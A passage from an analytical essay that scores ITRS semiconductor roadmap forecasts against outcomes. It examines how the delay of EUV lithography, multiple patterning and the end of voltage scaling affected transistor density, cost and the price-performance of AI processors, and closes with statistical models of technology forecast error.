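Counting transistors gives a check for 2016 that does not depend on the names. In 2001 the committee projected that high-performance processors would have 2,854 million transistors per square centimetre in 2016. *Looking to the Future*, an article on the last ITRS edition, describes the P100, a processor that NVIDIA sold for AI and scientific computing in 2016. It had 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, or about 2,460 million per square centimetre, which is 14 percent below the forecast. The committee expected density to double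 every three years, so the shortfall is equivalent to a delay of about eight months. One chip is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, and a graphics processor has a different layout from the processors the committee had in mind. Still, this is a very good result for a forecast made 15 years ahead.

### From half-pitch to a whole chip

The committee did less well on quantities that depended on more than the half-pitch. A DRAM cell, which stores one bit, has an area of

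a × half-pitch²,

where the factor a depends on the layout of the cell. For 2005, the committee forecast a factor of 4.4 in 1999, 6 in 2001 and 7.5 in 2003. Engineers were improving the layout much more slowly than it had hoped. The faster progress in half-pitch made up for most of this. The 1999 forecast for 2005 gives 4.4 × 100² = 44,000 square nanometres per cell, and the 2003 forecast gives 7.5 × 80² = 48,000. Each part of the forecast had changed a great deal, but the product had changed by only 9 percent.

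The capacity of a whole memory chip still fell behind, partly because price pressure led the committee to assume smaller chips. In 2001 the committee expected four-gigabit chips in production in 2007, each on 183 square millimetres of silicon. In 2003 it capped production chips at 140 square millimetres and moved the four-gigabit chip to 2008. Allan's slides, from March 2010, report that Samsung had begun to mass-produce a four-gigabit chip.

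The committee also underestimated how much work each chip would take. In 2001 it expected a processor to need 25 masks in both 2003 and 2005, but the 2003 ITRS tables list 29 for 2003 and 33 for 2005. Multiple patterning, which chipmakers adopted years later for their densest layers, added still more masks.

### Gate length

The gate is the part of a transistor that turns the current on and off, and a shorter gate switches faster. Chipmakers print the gate and then etch it down to a shorter final length.

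In 1999 the committee forecast a printed length of 45 nm for processors in 2008. It then found that chipmakers were ahead of schedule. In 2001 the printed length was 90 nm instead of the expected 100 nm, and the final length was only 65 nm. The committee therefore revised all its forecasts to show faster shrinkage, and by 2003 its forecast for 2008 was 32 nm. According to Allan, the printed length in 2008 was 47 nm, so the revisions had replaced an almost exactly right forecast with one that was a third too low.

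The thin insulating layer under the gate is a likely reason for the slowdown. A shorter gate needs a thinner insulator, and by 2001 that layer was already less than 2 nm thick and leaking current. The committee wrote that low-power chips might need a new insulating material by around 2005. Intel released the first chips with such a material in 2007, and a second company followed in 2009, according to Allan. The committee had foreseen the obstacle and named the right kind of solution, but the solution arrived two to four years after the projected date.

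### Clock frequency and supply voltage

The roadmap's largest numerical errors were in its forecasts of clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second. The table shows the forecasts from four editions in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of steps per second. An asterisk marks a value worked out from neighbouring entries or from the stated growth rate.

| Edition | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | End of the table |
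|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3.5 | 5.0* | 8.4* | 13.5 (2014) |
| 2001 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 28.8 (2016) |
| 2003 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 53.2 (2018) |
| 2007 | – | 4.7 | 5.9* | 14.3 (2022) |

The forecasts for 2007 became less accurate as 2007 approached. The committee's 1999 forecast was close to 4.7 GHz, which it later used as its starting value for 2007, and its 2003 forecast was twice that. Even the corrected curve of 2007 was probably too steep. Allan plots it beside Intel's Core i7, which ran at 3.33 GHz, and no processor has come close to 53 GHz.

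Sebastian Nickel's *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* traces how the committee lowered its expectations. The 2005 edition projected that the frequency would grow by about 17 percent a year, the 2007 edition by 8 percent, and the 2011 edition by about 4 percent. Over 15 years, these rates would multiply the frequency by about 11, 3 and 2, respectively. Nickel notes that later editions also measured frequency differently, but does not expect this to have affected the growth rate.

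Up to 2000 the committee assumed that clock frequency would double with each generation. Faster transistors would contribute a factor of 1.4, and designers would contribute another 1.4 by dividing the work into shorter steps, so that a signal passed through fewer transistors per clock cycle. In 2001 the committee recognised that designers could not shorten the steps indefinitely, and it planned to hold their length constant after a few more years. It kept the projected gains from faster transistors, but heat then limited those gains.

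A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance measures the charge that each transistor has to move when it switches. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues showed why shrinking had been so rewarding. If every dimension and the voltage fall to 0.7 of their previous values, capacitance also falls to 0.7 and frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4. The power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so the chip produces no more heat per square centimetre than before. If the voltage stays the same, however, the power per transistor stays the same too, and the heat per square centimetre doubles with each generation.

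Voltage could not keep falling, because a transistor that works at a low voltage never switches off completely and leaks current while idle. Dennard and colleagues had mentioned this in the same paper. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors accurately forecast that leakage would remain a fairly minor problem until 2004. A standard textbook on chip design warned in both 1995 and 2003 that power was becoming a dominant concern and that no new technology was about to solve it.

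The roadmap's own tables contained enough information to reveal the conflict. Between 2003 and 2010, according to the 2003 edition, a high-performance processor would go from 439 million to 2.2 billion transistors, a factor of 5.0. Its voltage would fall from 1.2 to 1.0 volts, a factor of 0.69 when squared, and its frequency would rise by a factor of 5.1. Capacitance per transistor falls roughly in line with the half-pitch, which would shrink from 100 to 45 nm, a factor of 0.45. Power would then rise by

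5.0 × 0.45 × 0.69 × 5.1 ≈ 8.

The chip's power would rise from 149 watts to 1,200 watts, but the same edition allowed only 218 watts in 2010. The 1,200-watt estimate assumes that the same share of the transistors switches in each clock cycle. Designers can reduce that share, for example by giving more of the chip to memory, but a fivefold reduction was a lot to expect. The same calculation for the 2001 edition gives about 730 watts.

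One reason for the mismatch may be that different working groups supplied the rows. The chip design group provided the frequencies, and the transistor group provided the voltages. In 2003 the committee raised the voltage it expected in 2010 from 0.6 to 1.0 volts, which implied more heat, yet in the same edition it raised the frequency for 2010 from 11.5 to 15.1 GHz. Nickel describes the voltage forecasts as far too optimistic until 2007, but the 2003 tables already contained much of the correction. The correction to the frequency forecast came later. The committee did not add total power to its list of reasons why frequency could not keep growing as before until 2007, when it noted that processors had levelled off at about 120 watts.

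The frequency error matters less to a forecast of computing power than its size suggests. Someone in 2001 could have estimated the power of a 2010 processor by multiplying the forecast transistor count by the forecast frequency. Compared with the Core i7, the frequency alone would have made that estimate about 3.5 times too high. But transistor count times frequency grew by 56 percent a year in the 2001 tables, so the error equals a delay of just under three years. The delay would have kept growing after 2010, because the tables had frequency rising indefinitely.

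### Larger wafers

A larger wafer carries more chips through each step of production. Increasing the diameter from 300 mm to 450 mm multiplies the area by 2.25. In 1999 the committee expected factories to start using 300 mm wafers in 2001, and they did. It expected 450 mm wafers by 2014.

The 450 mm date then moved earlier, to 2013 in the 2001 edition and to 2011 or 2012 in the 2003 edition. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they would work with suppliers towards a pilot line in 2012, with full production perhaps two or three years later. The committee changed its production date to 2014 to 2016. No factory ever reached volume production on 450 mm wafers, and the most advanced chips are still made on 300 mm wafers. *Looking to the Future* mentions a roadmap, older than any of these forecasts, that projected wafers of up to 400 mm.

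As with EUV, the committee started from when the industry would need larger wafers, and it published a date each time despite good grounds for doubt throughout. It reasoned that the industry had to keep cutting the cost of each transistor by about 29 percent a year, and that larger wafers would have to contribute if finer patterns and better designs fell short. But in 2001 it wrote that it was "far from clear" whether manufacturers could grow silicon crystals wide enough for them at an acceptable cost. In 2009 it added that the date depended on the whole supply chain being ready, as well as on the technology.

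### Forecasts of a halt

The committee also forecast when progress might stop. In 1999 it warned that the lack of solutions for the 100 nm node, the "Red Brick Wall", could block further shrinking by 2005. Two years later it thought the industry might hit the wall as early as 2003. DRAM makers passed 100 nm in about 2004 without a pause, so the warning was wrong about size. It was still a fair warning about speed, since leaking insulators were one of the main problems behind the wall and clock frequencies grew much more slowly in the years that followed.

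An essay in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) gives a more hopeful judgement. It was written in the mid-1990s, when DRAM chips held 4 or 16 megabits, and forecast no major physical limit to better productivity in silicon chips for at least the next 15 years. This was correct for half-pitch and density.

In the final edition of its roadmap, in 2015, the ITRS committee expected chipmakers to stop shrinking transistors horizontally in about 2021 and to build upwards instead. Flash memory makers had already begun stacking their cells. For processors, the date now looks too early, since chipmakers have kept buying machines that print finer patterns. But the shrinking has slowed. Gargini estimates that chips sold as "3 nm" have a half-pitch of about 12 nm, which means that the half-pitch has shrunk far less than the names suggest.

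### How often, and in which direction

Nobody seems to have published a systematic assessment of the roadmaps' accuracy. Nickel's review comes closest, but it deals mainly with frequency and voltage. The table below lists the forecasts that can be checked against later editions or products. A forecast counts as accurate if it was within a year of the right date or 10 percent of the right value. Lower voltage is better, so a voltage forecast that was too low was optimistic.

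| Edition | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 130 nm half-pitch | 2004 | 2002 | Pessimistic |
| 1999 | 130 nm half-pitch | 2002 | 2002 | Accurate |
| 1999 | 50 nm half-pitch | 2011 | About 2009 | Pessimistic |
| 1999 | Printed gate length, 2008 | 45 nm | 47 nm | Accurate |
| 1999 | Clock frequency, 2007 | 5.0 GHz | 4.7 GHz | Accurate |
| 1999 | Clock frequency, 2010 | 8.4 GHz | 3.3 GHz | Optimistic |
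| 1999 | Supply voltage, 2003 | 1.5 V | 1.2 V | Pessimistic |
| 1999 | 300 mm wafers | 2001 | 2001 | Accurate |
| 1999 | 450 mm wafers | 2014 | Never | Optimistic |
| 2001 | 45 nm half-pitch | 2010 | 2010 | Accurate |
| 2001 | 32 nm half-pitch | 2013 | By 2012 | Accurate |
| 2001 | 2,854 million transistors per cm² | 2016 | About eight months late | Accurate |
| 2001 | Four-gigabit DRAM | 2007 | Early 2010 | Optimistic |
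| 2001 | Masks per processor, 2003 | 25 | 29 | Optimistic |
| 2001 | Supply voltage, 2003 | 1.0 V | 1.2 V | Optimistic |
| 2001 | Clock frequency, 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz | Optimistic |
| 2001 | 450 mm wafers | 2013 | Never | Optimistic |
| 2003 | Clock frequency, 2007 | 9.3 GHz | 4.7 GHz | Optimistic |
| 2003 | Printed gate length, 2008 | 32 nm | 47 nm | Optimistic |
| 2003 | 450 mm wafers | 2011–12 | Never | Optimistic |
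| 2009 | 450 mm wafers | 2014–16 | Never | Optimistic |

Of the 21 forecasts, 11 were optimistic, seven accurate and three pessimistic. These totals depend on which rows are included, and the 450 mm wafer alone accounts for four of the optimistic forecasts. The differences between groups of rows are more informative than the totals.

Of the six forecasts for half-pitch and transistor density, four were accurate and two were pessimistic. Of the other 15 forecasts, 11 were optimistic. The EUV dates in the lithography chapters were similarly optimistic, with all but one borderline case too early. Chipmakers could reach a given half-pitch by several routes, including multiple patterning, so a setback with one route did not have to delay it. They had no comparable substitute for a lower voltage or a larger wafer.

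The errors also changed direction over time. Of the nine forecasts from the 1990s, three were pessimistic and two were optimistic, while nine of the 12 made from 2001 onwards were optimistic and none was pessimistic. The committee had watched the industry beat its schedule in the late 1990s, and it raised its forecasts for gate length and frequency just before progress slowed. A reader could not have corrected this changing bias with a constant factor, and adjusting the 2001 forecasts for the excessive caution of the 1994 edition would have made them even worse.

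### Targets, races and self-fulfilling dates

Many of the numbers were targets, as the committee often pointed out. In 2001 it warned that it would be a "serious mistake" to assume that the industry would achieve every number in the tables. It divided the red values into those the industry would reach, though perhaps late, and those it would never reach, because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would end. The tables printed both kinds in the same red, so readers could not tell them apart.

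Nickel asked several people in the industry whether the cuts of 2007 showed that the earlier editions had failed to predict the problem, or only that the industry had kept its targets ambitious until it had to admit defeat. Most who replied explained the technical causes. Only Dennard addressed the question, writing that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts". He added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." He thought Texas Instruments had given up much too early.

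Dennard's answer is about bets, and Nickel observes that a sensible bet depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. Suppose a chipmaker gives a new generation a 30 percent chance of arriving on time. If being ready for it would earn ten times what the preparation costs, the company should prepare and ask its suppliers to do the same. The date in its plan is then a reasonable target but a poor prediction. An outsider who copies that date into a forecast is using a date the company chose because of payoffs the outsider doesn't have.

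Ambitious targets can't fully explain the errors, though, because they should have made every row optimistic. The half-pitch forecasts of the 1990s were too pessimistic, which the committee attributed to companies racing to beat its dates. If each company plans to be a year ahead of the published date, the date will turn out to be pessimistic, and the next edition will bring it forward. This can continue only while companies are still able to speed up. In 2001 the committee thought DRAM makers might gain another year. Instead they settled into a pace of about two and a half years per step.

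Publishing a date can also make it come true, because suppliers who depend on one another can then aim for the same year. The committee acknowledged in its glossary that some observers described Moore's Law itself as a self-fulfilling prophecy. To the extent that they were right, the accurate half-pitch dates reflect coordination as much as foresight.

The other rows show the limits of this effect. Chipmakers wanted faster clocks at least as much as finer lines and had the same kind of published schedule for them, but clock speeds fell short because transistors leaked current. The 450 mm wafer also failed, although every edition gave a date for it and the three largest chipmakers publicly supported it. A shared date seems to have helped most where engineers already knew several ways to do the work and mainly had to coordinate their timing. The good record on half-pitch is therefore weak evidence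 about how well anyone can forecast a quantity that no industry has organised itself to deliver.

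## What happened to chips while EUV was late

Chipmakers met the roadmap's half-pitch dates even though, from about 2005 to 2019, they lacked the EUV machines that were meant to make this possible and that they had described as essential. Those years are imperfect evidence of how chipmakers managed without EUV, because they also lost the ability to lower voltages as transistors shrank. Any slowdown in that period therefore has at least two possible causes.

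### Printing lines finer than the machine can

Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* puts the limit of a single DUV exposure at a half-pitch of 40 nm. Chipmakers print smaller features in two main ways.

The simpler one is litho-etch-litho-etch. Engineers split the pattern between two masks so that neighbouring lines are never on the same mask. The factory prints the first half and etches it into a hard layer underneath. It then coats the wafer again and repeats the process with the second mask, whose lines fall in the gaps. Triple and quadruple versions use three and four masks.

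The method's weakness is that the two masks must be aligned precisely. Suppose a layer has 32 nm lines separated by 32 nm gaps, and the second mask lands 4 nm too far to the right. The gaps then alternate between 36 and 28 nm, and the narrow ones may cause short circuits. A single exposure that lands 4 nm off shifts all the lines together, so the gaps stay equal. In practice the method reduces the pitch by about 30 percent, according to Semiconductor Engineering, although two masks could in principle halve it.

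Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem by printing the lines only once. The factory prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at twice the final pitch. It covers them with a thin film of even thickness, then etches straight down until the film remains only on the mandrels' side walls. Removing the mandrels leaves two thin walls, called spacers, for each printed line. The spacers then serve as the mask for the final etch. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the factory instead uses the spacers as mandrels for a second round, so each printed line becomes four and a 160 nm pitch becomes 40 nm.

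The thickness of a film now sets the width of a line, and engineers can control a film's thickness more tightly than a mask's position. But spacers run in long parallel lines, and a circuit needs breaks in them, so the factory has to cut the lines with further exposures, which again have to be aligned precisely. Wires also can't turn corners within a layer, so designers need extra layers to connect them.

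### What the extra steps cost

In the investor slides *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond*, ASML's chief technology officer van den Brink (2014) counted the lithography steps at each node and the measurements needed to check that the patterns line up.

| Process | Lithography steps | Alignment measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 6 | 7 |
| 20 nm | 8 | 9–11 |
| 10 nm | 23 | 36–40 |
| 7 nm, all DUV | 34 | 59–65 |
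| 7 nm, all EUV | 9 | 12 |

The comparison of 34 steps with 9, which became a standard argument for EUV, can only cover the finest layers, because a processor already needed 33 masks in 2005, far more than the six steps listed for 28 nm. Over the whole chip, multiple patterning takes up to twice as many exposures, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*. Chipmakers also moved layers to EUV gradually. Jones (2020), in *SPIE 2020*, reports that the first 7 nm processes with EUV used it on five to seven layers, and the 5 nm processes that followed used it on 12 to 14.

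Van den Brink also compared the cost of one complicated wiring layer at 10 nm. If a single EUV exposure costs 100, four DUV exposures cost about 170 and still don't reproduce the pattern well enough. The workable DUV alternative spreads the wiring over two or three layers of straight lines, takes six to eight exposures, and costs more than 250. Restricting the design to straight lines also made the chip about 15 percent larger.

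ASML wanted to sell EUV machines, so its figures need checking against a buyer's. Mark Phillips of Intel told Semiconductor Engineering that an EUV exposure had to replace at least three DUV masks, and the steps that go with them, to be worth its cost. ASML's figures imply a slightly lower threshold of about 2.4 DUV exposures (100 / (170 / 4)). Both companies accepted that EUV would be worth its cost only on the most difficult layers.

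Multiple patterning was also becoming less practical with each node. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) estimates that a 5 nm process without EUV might need as many as 100 steps. By 2019, chipmakers could not have relied on multiple patterning alone for much longer.

### AI processors made without EUV

TSMC's first EUV process, N7+, entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019, according to TSMC (2019). By then, its original 7 nm process, N7, which used only DUV, had been in volume production for more than a year. Processors on sale before 2019 cannot have relied on EUV. These include NVIDIA's P100 (2016) and V100 (2017), and Google's first three generations of AI chips.

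The 2020 release date of NVIDIA's A100 doesn't show whether the chip was made with EUV, but NVIDIA (2020) identifies its process as N7, the version without EUV. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT, on V100s, and Meta trained its first LLaMA models on A100s. Much of the early work on large language models therefore ran on chips printed with DUV.

The table below gives the density of NVIDIA's largest data-centre chips, calculated from the transistor counts and areas that the hardware site Wccftech lists.

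| Processor | Year | Process | Transistors (billions) | Area (mm²) | Millions per mm² | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 | 2015 | "28 nm" | 8.0 | 601 | 13 | No |
| P100 | 2016 | "16 nm" | 15.3 | 610 | 25 | No |
| V100 | 2017 | "12 nm" | 21.1 | 815 | 26 | No |
| A100 | 2020 | "7 nm" | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | No |
| H100 | 2022 | "4 nm" | 80 | 814 | 98 | Yes |

NVIDIA designed the A100 for TSMC's N7 process, which did not use EUV. The chip came out a year after TSMC began production on N7+, which used EUV and was 15 to 20 percent denser. Designers choose a process years before a chip goes on sale, and N7 was probably the safer choice when NVIDIA committed to it. By the end of 2019, TSMC had received more than 100 finished designs for N7, including graphics and AI processors, according to its annual report. NVIDIA's flagship line did not use EUV until the H100, three years after the first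 EUV products.

### Transistor density

The area of a transistor shrank by about 25 percent a year over the decade to 2015, according to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Chris Mack, the lithographer who had bet his car against EUV. That pace was between the two the roadmap had assumed, which were halving the area every three years (21 percent a year) and every two years (29 percent). Chipmakers were supposed to have had EUV for years by then.

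A ten-year average can hide a slowdown near the end. *Moore's Law is Dead*, a 2014 series in Semiconductor Digest, points to a bend in the industry's scaling trend at the "32 nm" node, where chipmakers first needed double patterning for the critical layers. TSMC's next steps were uneven. AnandTech lists the area reductions that TSMC advertised, and there was none from 20 to 16 nm, where TSMC improved the transistor without shrinking it. From 16 to 7 nm, TSMC advertised a 70 percent reduction, which means 3.3 times the density.

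NVIDIA's processors show the same pauses. The company used 28 nm processes from 2012 to 2015, and the transistor density of its chips then nearly doubled in a year. Density rose by only 3 percent between the P100 and the V100, so NVIDIA added transistors by making the chip a third larger. It couldn't do this again because a lithography machine can't expose a chip much larger than 850 mm², as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* explains. The A100 got its extra transistors almost entirely from the 7 nm process, but its density was 2.5 times the V100's, not the advertised 3.3 times. Advertised figures usually describe a chip's logic circuits, and other parts such as memory shrink less.

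Transistor density doubled every 2.2 years from the M40 to the A100, or every 3.5 years if we count from 2012, when NVIDIA's first 28 nm chips came out. The second figure is fairer because the M40 used a process that was already old, so counting from its release makes growth look faster than it was.

If the lack of EUV had been holding transistor density back, we would expect density to rise faster once EUV arrived. Between NVIDIA's A100 and H100, it rose by half in two years, equivalent to doubling every 3.4 years, which is about the same pace as before. Two chips can't establish a trend, though, and shrinking transistors may have become harder for other reasons by 2022.

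### Cost per transistor

Chipmakers can keep raising density and still lose the economic benefit of it, because

cost per transistor = manufacturing cost per unit of area × area per transistor.

For decades, chipmakers held the cost per area roughly constant through better yields, larger wafers and faster machines. In the decade to 2015, however, it rose by about 10 percent a year, which Mack attributes to the difficulty of printing tiny features. The cost of a transistor therefore fell each year to 1.10 × 0.75 ≈ 0.83 of its previous value, instead of to 0.75 as it would have with a constant cost per area. It halved every 3.6 years instead of every 2.4, and over ten years it fell by a factor of 7 instead of 18.

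The delay caused part of that loss, because chipmakers used double patterning as a stopgap until EUV was ready, and double patterning takes twice as long as single patterning. But EUV machines are expensive too, so the cost would not have stayed constant even if EUV had arrived on time.

People in the industry disagreed about whether the cost stopped falling altogether after 28 nm, the last node at which foundries could print most layers in single exposures. Semiconductor Digest reports that John Chen, who managed NVIDIA's dealings with its manufacturers, called double patterning "a technological and economic discontinuity". Mack thought that people might look back on 2015 as the year the cost began to rise. Esin Terzioglu of Qualcomm, a large customer of the foundries, ended a chart of cost per gate in question marks and blamed lithography. But in the same year Bill Holt of Intel forecast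 that area and cost per function would fall faster than before. Van den Brink reproduced both forecasts and took a view between them. He said in eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* that 10 nm would be "a squeezed node that no one will like", with just enough cost reduction for chipmakers to go ahead with it.

Transistors get cheaper only when density rises faster than the cost of a wafer. On NVIDIA's chips, density rose by a factor of 1.9 from 28 to 16 nm, so the cost per transistor fell only if a finished 16 nm wafer cost less than 1.9 times as much as a 28 nm one. Foundry customers had paid for two new generations, 20 and 16 nm, but got only one shrink, which helps explain why they thought the decline had ended. From 16 to 7 nm, density rose by a factor of 2.6. If wafer costs had kept rising by 10 percent a year, they would have gone up by a factor of only 1.5 in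 the four years between the P100 and the A100, and the cost per transistor would have fallen by more than 40 percent. But that rate predates the heaviest use of multiple patterning, and chipmakers seldom publish what a wafer costs them. Most likely, the decline paused after 28 nm and then resumed more slowly, but the public figures can't rule out a longer pause.

### Computing per dollar

Buyers of AI hardware care about operations more than transistors. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* analysed 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, almost exactly the years of the delay. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 processors in the sample that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13.

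Whether this counts as a slowdown depends on the comparison. Epoch AI cites one estimate that the price-performance of ordinary processors had doubled every 2.32 years since 1940, and a 2001 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus of 1.6 years. Doubling every 2.46 years from 2005 to 2019 multiplies price-performance by 52. The 2.32-year rate would have multiplied it by 66, and Nordhaus's rate by about 430, so the shortfall is a factor of between 1.3 and 8. The older estimates used different measures of computing, and the end of falling voltages must account for much of the larger shortfall.

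Design improvements also hid part of any slowdown the delay caused. The V100 was barely denser than the P100, but it introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. According to NVIDIA, the V100's tensor cores perform 125 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much of AI training. That is four times the 31 trillion its ordinary cores perform. NVIDIA then used the A100's additional transistors mainly to extend this advantage. The A100's tensor cores were 2.5 times as fast as the V100's with 16-bit numbers, while its ordinary cores were only 25 percent faster with 32-bit numbers.

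*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured these gains from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years with 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years with 32-bit numbers, while release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Together, these trends imply that price-performance doubled roughly every 2.0 years with 16-bit numbers and every 2.5 years with 32-bit numbers, close to Epoch AI's estimates. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so programs limited by bandwidth gained less than these figures suggest.

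Progress since then has been faster, although the newer estimate uses a different method from the earlier study's. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips, weighted by what buyers spent on each chip, doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. Most of the chips in that period were made with EUV, but density rose only modestly from the A100 to the H100, which suggests that design again contributed more than lithography.

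### Did Moore's Law stall?

Dan Hutcheson, the analyst who noted in 2011 that the makers of light sources had missed every schedule, thinks "Moore's Law actually stalled" between immersion and EUV (Hutcheson 2023, *SPIE ALP. Inventory out of control*). He says lithographers could not agree on whether further shrinking was possible and went off in different directions, but he gives no figures. The pauses at 28 and 16 nm fit his description, but density rose fivefold between 2012 and 2020, which does not fit a stall that lasted the whole period.

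His best evidence is Intel. In 2015, when Neisser and Wurm described the state of lithography, the industry planned to start making 10 nm chips in 2016. Intel shipped a few in 2018 and reached volume production in 2019, about three years late. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors in April 2018 that the process was yielding too few working chips. He blamed an ambitious target of 2.7 times the previous generation's density and the number of times Intel had to pattern some layers to reach it. Small losses compound over many steps. If each step spoils 1 percent of the chips, six steps leave 94 percent working and 34 steps leave 71 percent.

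With EUV, Intel could have replaced several of those exposures with one, so EUV's delay probably contributed to Intel's. But TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018 with the same kind of DUV machines, and the finest wiring at that node had a pitch of 36 to 40 nm, according to Imec. Intel's wiring at its 10 nm node was about as fine. Intel also introduced cobalt wires and a new placement of the transistor's contacts in the same generation, which gave its engineers more to get right at once.

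The two companies' records suggest that multiple patterning made each new node riskier as well as more expensive. TSMC made the technique work, but Intel, which had led the industry for decades, did not. A forecast based on Intel's schedule would have been wrong by three years, even though the industry on average slowed only modestly. AI developers avoided the worst of the delays because NVIDIA bought its largest chips from TSMC.

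The risk was hard to avoid because chipmakers had to commit early. Greg McIntyre of Imec told Semiconductor Engineering that they had to fix the main features of a process about two years before starting production. For a 7 nm process due in late 2017, that meant deciding in late 2015, when EUV sources at customers' sites were still far below the required power. A chipmaker that chose EUV might have had no process ready in 2017, while one that chose DUV was committed to it for that generation, even if EUV then improved faster than expected.

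### The chips that nobody made

No one can observe the chips that factories would have made if EUV had arrived on time. The closest available comparison is between TSMC's two 7 nm processes, N7 and N7+, where adding EUV to a few layers of N7+ raised density by 15 to 20 percent. That probably understates what EUV could do, because N7+ was a revision of an existing process. TSMC's 5 nm process, designed for EUV on many more layers, reduced area by 45 percent compared with N7, making it 1.8 times as dense. That overstates EUV's effect, since it includes every other improvement TSMC made in two years.

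Earlier EUV might also have brought every later node forward. If it had put the industry two years ahead by 2019, and price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, a dollar would have bought about 1.8 times as much computing by then. The two-year lead is only an assumption. A longer one is conceivable, but the industry would have hit the same heat problems sooner, and DUV would have received less of the money that made it so productive.

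Even if ASML had delivered on time in 2009, the machine that planners had in mind in 2004 would have been too slow with the resists that chipmakers turned out to need. An earlier machine would have changed the chips of the 2010s only if its light source had also been stronger than planned.

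## What studies of technology forecasts add, and how far one case can carry

All 14 forecasts of EUV production were too early, but they concern a single event. Studies that pool many technologies can show whether errors of that size and direction are typical. Some extrapolate a trend, such as the cost of a transistor. Others score predictions of when a particular invention would be ready.

### Extrapolating cost trends

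In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar power and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six forecasting rules by hindcasting. For each year in a record, they fitted each rule to the earlier data only, extrapolated it, and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed.

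Under the generalised form of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, from 1936, they fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the two were nearly tied because production of almost every technology grew exponentially. If total production doubles every two years, for example, a 20 percent fall per doubling is the same as a 20 percent fall every two years. The size of the errors depended far more on the technology than on the rule.

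Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such extrapolations should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount, the trend, plus a random shock. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so the effects of the shocks are permanent.

A forecast made τ years ahead then goes wrong for two reasons. One is the new shocks. If K is the standard deviation of a single year's shock, the sum of τ independent shocks has a variance of K²τ. The other is that the forecaster has to estimate the trend from past data. With m past yearly changes, the estimate has a variance of K²/m, and extrapolating it over τ years multiplies that by τ². Together these give

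expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from the estimated trend. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30 with five past changes and 12.7 with 37, so the longer record reduces the typical error by about a third. A short record also leaves the forecaster unsure of K, which raises the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K², by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for five changes and 1.06 for 37.

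Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead from only five past changes. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The likely reason is that shocks persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Their corrected formula is

expected squared error = K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²),

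where θ measures the persistence. A value of 0.63 fits the hindcasts, and a value of zero gives back the simpler formula. Farmer and Lafond had to use one θ for all the technologies because most of the records are too short to estimate it separately.

### A transistor five and ten years out

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, or about 39 percent. K was 0.24, and the record gives 37 yearly changes. For a five-year forecast, τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/37 ≈ 5.68, and the corrected formula gives

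0.24² × (2.62 × 5.68 − 1.26) / 1.40 ≈ 0.56.

The square root is 0.75, and e^0.75 ≈ 2.1, so about two thirds of such forecasts should be within a factor of 2.1 of the actual cost.

| | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast fall in cost | 12-fold | 150-fold |
| Typical error, independent shocks | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 2.4 |
| Typical error, persistent shocks | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 3.2 |
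| 95 percent range, persistent shocks | Factor of 4.3 either way | Factor of 9.5 either way |
| Typical error expressed as time | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

The ten-year range is wide, from a 16-fold fall in cost to a 1,400-fold fall, but the trend is so fast that a factor of 3.2 corresponds to only 2.3 years of progress (1.15 / 0.50). Memory chips were less steady, with a trend of 0.45 and a K of 0.38, and their typical ten-year error is about four years. By comparison, Computable's ten-year forecast for EUV was 12 years off.

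These results apply to technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs did not fall reliably over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which ones to drop. The database contains only products that companies made and sold for years, so it excludes technologies cancelled before they reached the market, like electron projection.

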